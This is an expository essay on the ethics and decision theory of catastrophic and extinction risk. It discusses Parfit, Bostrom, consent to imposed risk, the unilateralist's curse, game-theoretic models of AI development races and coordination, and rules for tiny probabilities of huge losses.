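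A budget can also mislead planners, because it counts risks that have already passed. Once people have survived 50 of the projects, the chance of catastrophe in the other 50 is 39%. A planner who rejected an extremely valuable project only because previous ones had used up the allowance would be giving weight to disasters that never happened, instead of judging the project by how much it puts at stake.

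The expected loss from a gamble depends on what people do later. If they will take a 1% gamble every year regardless, humanity's expected future is about 100 years, and an additional 1% gamble today shortens it by about one year. If they would take no more gambles and humanity would then last a billion years, the expected loss from the same gamble is 10 million years. Caution today is therefore worth far more if others will also be cautious. This is the strongest argument for a shared budget, because without one each decision-maker can reasonably say that somebody else will probably destroy the future anyway.

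### Parfit's three outcomes

The billion-year future plays a central part in a famous comparison. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to consider three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, but that most people would think the opposite. Most people would be right if only deaths counted, because with 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and killing everyone adds only 80 million. Parfit's reason was that civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt and maintained a population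 of 8 billion and lived for 80 years each, about 10¹⁷ people would live in that time, over 12 million times as many as are alive today.

Utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Parfit pointed out that people who care more about science, art and moral progress should agree with them, since the greatest achievements are probably still to come. The comparison assumes that the surviving 1% could recover. A war that killed 99% of people and left the rest with little hope of rebuilding would cause much of the same loss as extinction.

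Future people may also gain from a technology, so counting them does not necessarily lower the break-even probability. If a technology would make every future life 10% better, and the only alternative is to give it up forever, G is a tenth of L and p* is 9%. Usually, though, people can wait, so refusing today loses them only the benefit during the delay.

### Delay against risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of the total, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction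 risk. Bostrom therefore says that cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The argument depends on an impersonal view, on which the lives of possible future people count. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, count. If extinction is a possible result, these are roughly the people now alive. Sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom in 2003 placed that loss on the same broad scale as world poverty and disease. Somebody who holds this view must also worry that people now alive will die of old age before a new technology arrives.

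In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or nearly 0.8% of the population each year. If launching superintelligence successfully would have given all of them vastly longer lives, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by nearly 0.8 percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point then justifies about 15 months of delay instead of 10 million years. This is why Bostrom could defend almost unlimited patience in one paper and a break-even risk of 97% in another.

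Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. Parfit imagined a nuclear energy policy that raises living standards now but causes a catastrophe centuries later. The policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who is born. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was worse for no one, so a strictly person-affecting view gives no reason to object to it.

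An impersonal view that adds up happiness has a different problem. It implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one whose members all flourish, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided both problems and admitted he had not found one.

### What successors mean to people now

A person-affecting view might still give great weight to extinction if people alive today need successors. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine we learn that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. Much of what we do would probably seem less worthwhile. Cancer research, for example, may take generations to produce a cure, which would then help people for generations more.

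Part of our horror would be for friends and family who died early, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. People sink into apathy and despair as the last generation ages, which Scheffler finds plausible. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We carry on with our projects knowing that everyone now alive will die, but we might not if we knew that nobody would replace us.

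Scheffler acknowledges that the evidence is a thought experiment and a novel. People might also find enough meaning in friendship, music or good food to make up for the projects they lost. Scheffler finds it hard to believe that the despair would come only from disappointed expectations, and that people who had always known they were the last generation would therefore feel fine.

The argument is also harder to apply to a gamble, because the despair comes from knowing that the end is near, and a disaster without warning would leave nobody time to despair. Scheffler would presumably reply that we care about what happens after our deaths, not only about our experience of expecting it, so extinction would defeat people's purposes even if they never knew about it.

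Even so, concern for successors would raise each person's stake by some multiple of the value of their own life, not by a factor of millions. The patient who could gain 20 years or lose 40 had a break-even risk of 33%. If everyone faced that gamble together, and each cared as much about humanity's survival as about their own remaining years, the loss would double and the break-even risk would fall to 20%. If they cared ten times as much, it would fall to about 4%.

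### Discounting and doubts about the future

Discounting the future, which means counting each year for slightly less than the year before, reduces the stakes. At 1% a year, an endless future is worth about 100 times as much as the present year. A year's delay then loses 1% of the total, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay. Bostrom thought the case for putting safety before speed could hold under some discounting, but his figure of 10 million years of delay does not hold at this rate.

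Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they are lived later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A better reason to discount the future is that it may never arrive. A constant 1% annual risk of extinction has the same mathematical effect as a 1% discount rate. Anyone who expects that risk to last forever should therefore think humanity has relatively little to lose. The argument from the distant future is strongest for people who think the present is dangerous but later centuries could be much safer.

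The future might also be bad. Scheffler remarks that the end of the world would stop torture and oppression as well as love and creativity, and that it is not immediately obvious which matters more. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one. The expected value is then a fifth of that of a certain good future. A fifth of 10¹⁷ good lives is still enormous, so moderate doubt does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction. But if a bad future is at least as likely as a good one, concern for future people gives no reason to prevent extinction, and the only remaining reason is the harm to people alive now.

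### The risk of refusing

The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people must refuse extinction risks from now on, because anyone who accepts one for a good reason will keep finding good reasons to accept more, until one of them ends in extinction. This is a prediction about human weakness, since people could in principle take one risk and refuse the rest. The essay allows an exception for a technology that would lower the overall danger.

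That exception can be large. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year from war, disease and other causes, which adds up to 9.5% over a century. A new technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone at launch, but if it works it will cut the annual risk to 0.01%. Launching it lowers the total risk over the century to about 2%, including the risk at launch. Waiting ten years for a safer version would help only if the launch risk fell below about 0.1%, because people would still face the 0.1% annual risk while they waited.

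A commenter on the essay accepted that successful AI might end the series of gambles instead of adding another, but thought the risk of literal extinction from anything else was extremely small for the foreseeable future. If that risk is one in a million per year, launching AI with a 1% risk of extinction is as dangerous as 10,000 years without it.

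## Who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone

A surgeon may operate on a patient who accepts a 5% risk of dying, but not on a stranger who hasn't consented, however good the stranger's odds would be. Nobody can get consent from 8 billion people, many of them small children. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between risking one's own life and risking someone else's, so utilitarians can largely ignore this problem. The distinction matters to most other people, so they will still ask who is entitled to take a gamble on humanity's behalf, even if it is good for humanity on average.

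### Why driving is allowed

Ordinary life constantly exposes other people to risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the examples of brakes failing and a short circuit in an appliance starting a fire. The simplest rule, that nobody may expose anyone else to a risk without their consent, would therefore forbid driving to work. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

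One possible solution is that only risks above some threshold violate the right. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) concludes that the problem seems fatal to the right unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies. A threshold for each person's risk would also ignore how many people face it. Under a limit of one in 100,000, a driver could impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on one pedestrian, and a laboratory could impose the same risk on everyone on Earth, although the laboratory's expected harm is 8,000 deaths.

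Another way to justify imposing risks on others is fair exchange. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, and nearly everyone benefits from roads, so each person can accept the risks that others impose in return for the freedom to impose similar ones. This works because the combined risk stays small. If 200 countries each had the right to take one independent 1% risk of human extinction, and all of them used it, the exchange would be fair but the chance of extinction would be about 87%. If only a few laboratories could take such risks, the total would be lower, but a farmer in Malawi would get no comparable freedom in return, so the exchange would be fair only if the farmer gained enough from the technology itself.

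Hypothetical consent depends on what people could reasonably accept, not on what they have actually agreed to. Contractualists, who hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person affected by it, disagree about whether to judge people's complaints by the risks they face beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to them (ex post). On the ex ante view, a pedestrian who benefits from ambulances has no complaint about a small risk of being hit by one, but on the ex post view, the complaint of whoever is killed counts in full, however unlikely the death was, and easily outweighs other people's convenience. Holm defends the ex post version as viable in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

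Hypothetical consent doesn't require survivors, so it can apply to extinction. But people differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. If a technology would either add 20 years to everyone's life or kill everyone, someone with 60 years left would break even in expected years of life at a 25% risk, and someone with 8 years left at 71%. Sick and poor people may also have more to gain. If the gamble must be acceptable to everyone, the risk can be no higher than the most cautious reasonable person would accept.

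Compensation is the remedy that fails most completely. A driver can pay the person they injure, or the family of someone they kill, but extinction would leave nobody to pay. It would also leave nobody to sue, so the prospect of paying damages doesn't deter anyone. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than people could realistically repair. This principle would rule out risking extinction, but a strict version would also forbid driving, because a single death is beyond repair too.

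A company could still pay people in advance. At $10 million per statistical life, the payment for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would be about $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion for everyone. The $10 million figure is American, and many people would accept less, perhaps only because they are poor. Still, a company that couldn't afford the payment would be imposing a risk that it couldn't pay people to accept.

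Requiring actual consent from everyone would be unworkable even if everyone could vote. If each of 8 billion voters had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal would be 99.97%. Democracies avoid this problem by letting majorities impose risks on minorities, but only within one country. An American government that approved a risk to all of humanity would represent about 4% of the people exposed to it.

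### Each person's caution or the total

If people let somebody else choose for them, that person must decide whose attitude to risk to use. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls a version of this the moral proxy problem and asks whether a machine such as a self-driving car should choose as its user would or as a designer responsible for every such car would.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But caution looks unreasonable from the position of a designer who must settle 100 such choices at once. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always gambling would save 150 on average, with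 a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Driving raises the same conflict. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A designer choosing for 100,000 such cases would expect about 300 deaths from staying in the lane and about 200 from changing lanes. A driver facing one case might still prefer to stay, to rule out killing two people. Unlike Samuelson's colleague with the coin tosses, neither is inconsistent, because they are different people facing different choices.

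Thoma thinks both positions have drawbacks. If designers copy each user's caution, more people will almost certainly die. If they judge by the total across all users, companies and governments will override users on questions where reasonable people disagree, and users will have to live with decisions they would never have made.

The case for judging by the total depends on there being many independent choices, but releasing a technology that might kill everyone is a single decision. It resembles one rescue with everyone at the scene, so good and bad luck can't even out over many cases. Car makers could respect people's different attitudes to risk by letting each driver choose a setting, but a risk to all of humanity can't be set person by person. Buchak's principle of using the most cautious reasonable attitude for strangers therefore applies more strongly here than to cars, where caution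 predictably leads to more deaths.

### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has covered only cases where one person or organisation decides. When several people or organisations can each impose the same risk, the result can be reckless even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts only if they judge that the action would benefit the common good, but their judgments contain random errors. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead. This becomes more likely as the group grows, just as repeating a gamble makes disaster more likely.

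Suppose ten laboratories have each built a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each laboratory would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, even if the average bid is accurate. Likewise, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. In 1859 many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

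The 65% figure holds only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would either all be wrong or all be right, and the chance of a release would be 10%. Real laboratories share some methods and staff, so the true chance would lie in between.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the laboratories share their evidence. If they can't communicate, each can ask whether the release would still look good if all the others had judged it harmful. They can also defer to a vote. If release required at least six of the ten laboratories to judge the system safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Requiring all ten to agree would lower it further, but if the system were safe and each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one would block the release 65% of the time.

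One objection is that dissidents and eccentrics have often done good by acting against their colleagues' judgment, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did by leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independence helped them. A simpler reply applies to extinction, because a society can learn from a maverick's mistake only if it survives.

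### Racing to be first

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no one is selfish. Rivalry adds a second danger, because a team that wants to win may knowingly accept a risk it would otherwise reject.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

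Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

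When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A single team would take no risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their skill. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill, or both teams' skills. A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows that it is behind or that its rival is close behind.

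The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The most extreme ones assume e = 1, which means that a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster that may kill its own members. That is a strange attitude, and few people would admit to it. But the model does show why the risk can be very high even if every team would prefer full safety if it were alone.

### A rival who will proceed anyway

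The same logic doesn't require such extreme hatred. Suppose two laboratories can each wait or proceed with a dangerous project. If both wait, each gets 0. Winning safely is worth 20 to a laboratory, losing to a rival costs it 20, and a disaster costs each of them 100. One laboratory working alone has a 20% risk of causing a disaster. If both proceed, they hurry, the total risk rises to 25%, and each has an even chance of winning. One laboratory's expected payoffs are:

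| | Rival waits | Rival proceeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laboratory waits | 0 | −36 |
| Laboratory proceeds | −4 | −25 |

Proceeding alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100, or −4, so the laboratory would rather wait. Its break-even risk is 20/120, or about 17%. But if the rival will proceed anyway, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (−20) − 0.2 × 100, or −36. Joining the race has an expected payoff of −25, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the 25% risk of disaster. The laboratory would therefore join at any total risk up to 36%, more than twice the risk it would accept alone.

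Both laboratories are better off if both wait, and neither then gains by proceeding alone. They can still end up racing if each suspects the other will proceed. With these payoffs, proceeding gives a laboratory the better expected payoff once it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that its rival will proceed.

The laboratories' choices also depend on how much harm the disaster would do. If the harm is below 80, or four times the value of winning, each laboratory will proceed whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the harm is above 320, each will wait whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in a model of two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause. When the countries are unequal, the leader, which will probably win anyway, pauses for safety, while the country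 behind races for a chance to overtake it.

Even a laboratory that values human survival at far more than sixteen times a commercial victory might join the race, because waiting prevents only the risk that the laboratory itself would add. In the table, this is five percentage points. If joining added only one point, the laboratory would join unless a disaster were at least 80 times as bad as winning was good. If joining added nothing, because the rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the laboratory would join however bad the disaster was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of the race to human-level AI, where players who fear coming second proceed as if there were no risk of a shared catastrophe.

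The argument from a rival therefore holds only if the rival will really proceed and joining adds little danger. People can easily be wrong about whether the rival will proceed. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

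*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the belief that a rival is racing as one of four assumptions behind the case for an American race to human-level AI, and argues that racing is hard to justify even for people who share much of that outlook. The table also leaves out everyone else's interests. For someone who belongs to neither laboratory and doesn't care which one wins, the second laboratory's decision to join adds five points of risk and brings no benefit.

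### Restraint and careless rivals

Many developers would answer that everybody should care who wins, because careless people will make the decision if careful people hold back. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. In a second essay with the same title, published two months later, he rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it.

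Suppose a careful laboratory would run a 10% risk of disaster and a careless one 30%. If the careful laboratory withdraws, the risk is 30%. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 20%, so staying makes everyone safer. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry and adds ten percentage points to each one's risk, the average is 30% again and staying achieves nothing. If it adds more than ten points, staying increases the risk.

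Another problem with the argument is that any laboratory can make it. Two laboratories can each sincerely believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong. A laboratory that overestimates its own caution is especially likely to stay in the race, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Outsiders would need evidence of a laboratory's caution other than its own opinion, such as a record of delaying products when tests went badly.

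### What an agreement would need

If laboratories race mainly because they expect others to, the obvious answer is for all of them to stop together. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

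*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why, using a model in which two firms advance a technology that becomes riskier as it improves, and either can stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. Both may race until disaster is certain if each detects the other's stopping too slowly, or has too little trust that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

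This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model learn how close their rivals are before making a single, final choice, which gives them a reason to cut corners. If a team instead sees a rival slow down while there is still time to respond, it has a reason to slow down too. An agreement should therefore reveal whether firms are keeping to it, but it needn't reveal every detail of their progress.

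Firms also hide their most advanced systems for a time before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. It finds that a longer delay between building a system and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Inspectors would therefore need to see the systems inside the laboratories as well as those on sale.

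Even with perfect information, self-interest may restrain firms only when the risk is very high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances steadily, and firms face a risk of disaster whenever they get ahead of it. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits by 20% a year, and a rival's lowers them by 10%. If the risk is constant whenever firms are ahead, they can sustain restraint only if it exceeds 5% a year, and racing remains a stable outcome up to 10% a year. These firms would run a 4% annual risk indefinitely, which comes to more than 50% over 20 years. The model assumes that firms care only about losing their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. A government could make them count some of it through taxes or penalties, if these applied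 before a disaster.

Making defeat less damaging would also help. If the winner in the two-laboratory example had to share enough that the loser gained 10 instead of losing 20, waiting while the rival proceeds would give −12 and joining would give −13.75. Each laboratory would wait regardless of what it expected the other to do, so they would no longer need to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend joint projects and shared discoveries as ways to reduce enmity.

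By September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies had endorsed slowing down, though ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that this is harder in practice. In November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But some companies' safety policies allow them to relax their limits if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

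An agreement among laboratories would deal with the race, but everyone else would still not have consented. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those who can take an action may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability. In their example, two of the three agents who could act are in favour, so a majority vote among the three would approve the action even though almost all of the millions of people affected are against it.

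## Decision rules for very unlikely and very large losses

Suppose a laboratory has a medical technology that would save 400,000 lives a year for ten years, or 4 million in all, until a safer alternative replaces it. Nobody could recall it after its release, and there is a chance that it would kill everyone. The engineers' best estimate of that chance is one in a million, but they think there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and the true figure is one in a thousand. People who accept these numbers can still disagree about whether to release the technology, because they follow different decision rules.

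### Expected utility and the size of the future

The simplest rule is to compare expected deaths with lives saved. If a technology would save 4 million lives but might kill all 8 billion people, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about one in 2,000. A one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the lives saved, while a one-in-a-thousand risk means 8 million, twice as many as the lives saved.

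Since the engineers don't know which figure is right, they take the average:

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000.

This gives about 807,000 expected deaths, so the laboratory should go ahead. Nearly all of those deaths come from the 10% chance that the engineers have missed something. Lowering their best estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would only reduce expected deaths to 800,000.

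The answer changes if future people count. Parfit's billion-year future contains about 10¹⁷ of them, which lowers the break-even probability to one in 25 billion. Even if the engineers were sure of their one-in-a-million estimate, the expected loss would be 100 billion lives, and the laboratory would have to refuse whether the technology saved 4 million people or 4 billion. Anyone who thinks the future could be ten times bigger must make the limit ten times stricter, so the decision depends mainly on the largest future that people are willing to take seriously.

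### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found that expected losses can grow without limit even without assuming an enormous future. His main example was global warming. Using 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and adding an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated about a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the Earth by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, and his "dismal theorem" describes how that uncertainty affects a cost-benefit analysis.

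The argument starts with a bell curve of possible shocks to the economy. If we know how wide the curve is, extreme shocks are so improbable that we can ignore them. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of past observations, few of them extreme. We therefore have to average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The average has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a shock falls relatively slowly as its size increases. For example, the probability might fall as the tenth power of the size, making a shock twice as large about 1,000 times less likely.

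The harm grows much faster than the probability falls. Suppose we measure a shock by how many times it cuts consumption tenfold. With a gamma of 2, each tenfold cut makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much to the people affected. Going from five tenfold cuts to ten makes the shock about 1,000 times less likely, but makes an extra dollar 10 billion times more valuable. Shocks further into the tail therefore add more and more to the expected value of an extra dollar, which grows without limit. People would then give up any amount of consumption today to guarantee a little more in the future. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough to remove this problem.

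People would starve long before ten tenfold cuts in consumption, which would leave each person with a ten-billionth of what they consume now. Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The floor makes the expected loss finite, but the size of that loss can depend heavily on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

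The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he examined in more detail in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. A society whose utility function met this condition would pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million, which no real society would do.

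Expected utility stops being finite only if the tail is also fat enough compared with people's risk aversion. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, and expected utility stays finite as long as gamma, the measure of risk aversion, is below k + 2. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and gamma is 2.5, but not when k is 1 and gamma is 3.5. Weitzman's tail is much fatter than this because it applies to the logarithm of consumption.

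Nordhaus also looked for such tails in the data. Ice cores covering 400,000 years suggested that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by no more than about 12°C, and the theorem does not apply if warming has a firm upper limit. In records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, declines in output of more than 50% made up about 1% of observations, and the tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply. These records are only modestly reassuring about a global catastrophe, since a ruined country could still trade with the rest of the world.

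He gives the example of building codes near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners who ignore any earthquake rarer than once a century decide to ban buildings within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis, including ever rarer earthquakes. If the distance soon settles, the planners have an answer, though rare earthquakes may matter a lot to it. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy. The laboratory's decision is like the first case if only people now alive count, because no disaster can kill more than 8 billion of them. It is like the second if future people also count and there is no limit to how many there could be.

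In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that cutting off the tail of the distribution makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on where the tail is cut. This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with Nordhaus's main point that the expected loss need not be infinite. However, a finite loss that could be 8 billion lives or 10¹⁷ is hardly a better basis for a risk threshold than an infinite one.

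### The price of ignoring long shots

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that any rule that keeps tiny probabilities from dominating a decision must sometimes reject a much larger gain because it is slightly less likely. They imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

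Every way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, meaning that it favours giving up any sure benefit, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough gain.
- It is timid, meaning that it sometimes forbids even a slight reduction in the chance of a benefit, however much larger the benefit would become.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

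The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough gain can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A chain of such trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and by transitivity, the last ticket is better than the first.

A planner who is reckless about losses would let 4 million people die to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a big enough disaster. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse. Standard utilitarianism implies this view because it counts each additional death as being as bad as the one before.

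The most natural way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on how bad a loss can be. Suppose the badness of losing n billion lives is n/(n + 1), which never exceeds 1. Refusing the technology costs 4 million lives, for a badness of about 0.004. Extinction, counting 10¹⁷ future people, has a badness of almost exactly 1. The break-even probability of extinction is therefore about one in 250, so the laboratory could go ahead even at a risk of one in a thousand.

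The same formula gives the certain death of 2 billion people a badness of 0.67 and a coin toss that ends humanity on tails a badness of only 0.5, so a planner who used it would prefer the coin toss. Beckstead and Thomas consider upper limits on badness especially implausible because such limits encourage extreme gambling when things are already bad.

Timid rules can also make a decision depend on remote events that nobody can influence. If the planner learned that a disaster in another galaxy killed 100 billion people long ago, and counted them in n, the break-even probability for the laboratory would fall from one in 250 to about one in 25,000. It is hard to see why those deaths should affect the decision about the laboratory.

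If value has no upper limit, recklessness implies that some gamble is better than every prize it offers, so anyone who won a prize would trade it for another turn. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that recklessness might be excused because people can't really imagine such large numbers and may be wrong to trust their intuitions about them. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible but are also reluctant to give up transitivity.

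### Cutoffs

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. People routinely do something like this, since nobody could investigate every remote danger before crossing the road. A cutoff is unavoidable when deciding which risks to look into, but it works less well as a rule for risks that people have already noticed.

Suppose the laboratory ignores any risk below one in 100,000. It can then disregard the engineers' best estimate of one in a million, but not the average of one in 10,000. If it counts future people, it should release the technology when it uses the best estimate and refuse when it uses the average.

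A more basic difficulty is that people can divide any risk into smaller ones. If the technology could cause extinction in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million, the total risk is one in 10,000, yet each individual risk is below the cutoff. A planner could do the same by dividing a year's risk into days. With enough division, the cutoff would exclude every risk, because any outcome described in enough detail is extremely improbable.

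Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. The planner asks how likely it is that things will turn out as badly as a given outcome or worse, rather than checking each outcome separately. All 1,000 routes to extinction then count together, so splitting extinction into separate routes no longer changes whether the planner ignores it.

Tail discounting still creates an abrupt jump at the cutoff. A chance of 10⁸⁰ deaths just below the cutoff is treated as no worse than a chance of a single death just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. A developer would therefore have a strong incentive to get the official estimate slightly under the cutoff, and little reason to reduce the risk further.

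### Caps, worst cases and precaution

A cap on the probability of ruin also draws a line, but for the opposite purpose. A cutoff allows people to ignore a risk below the line, while a cap forbids a risk above it whatever the benefits. With a cap of one in 100,000, the laboratory could release the technology if it were sure of the best estimate, but not if it used the average. It would have to refuse even if the technology saved 4 billion lives. Below the cap, the planner can still weigh the risk against the benefits, so a cap doesn't have to treat small risks as harmless. (A cap on each decision must also allow for how many decisions there will be.)

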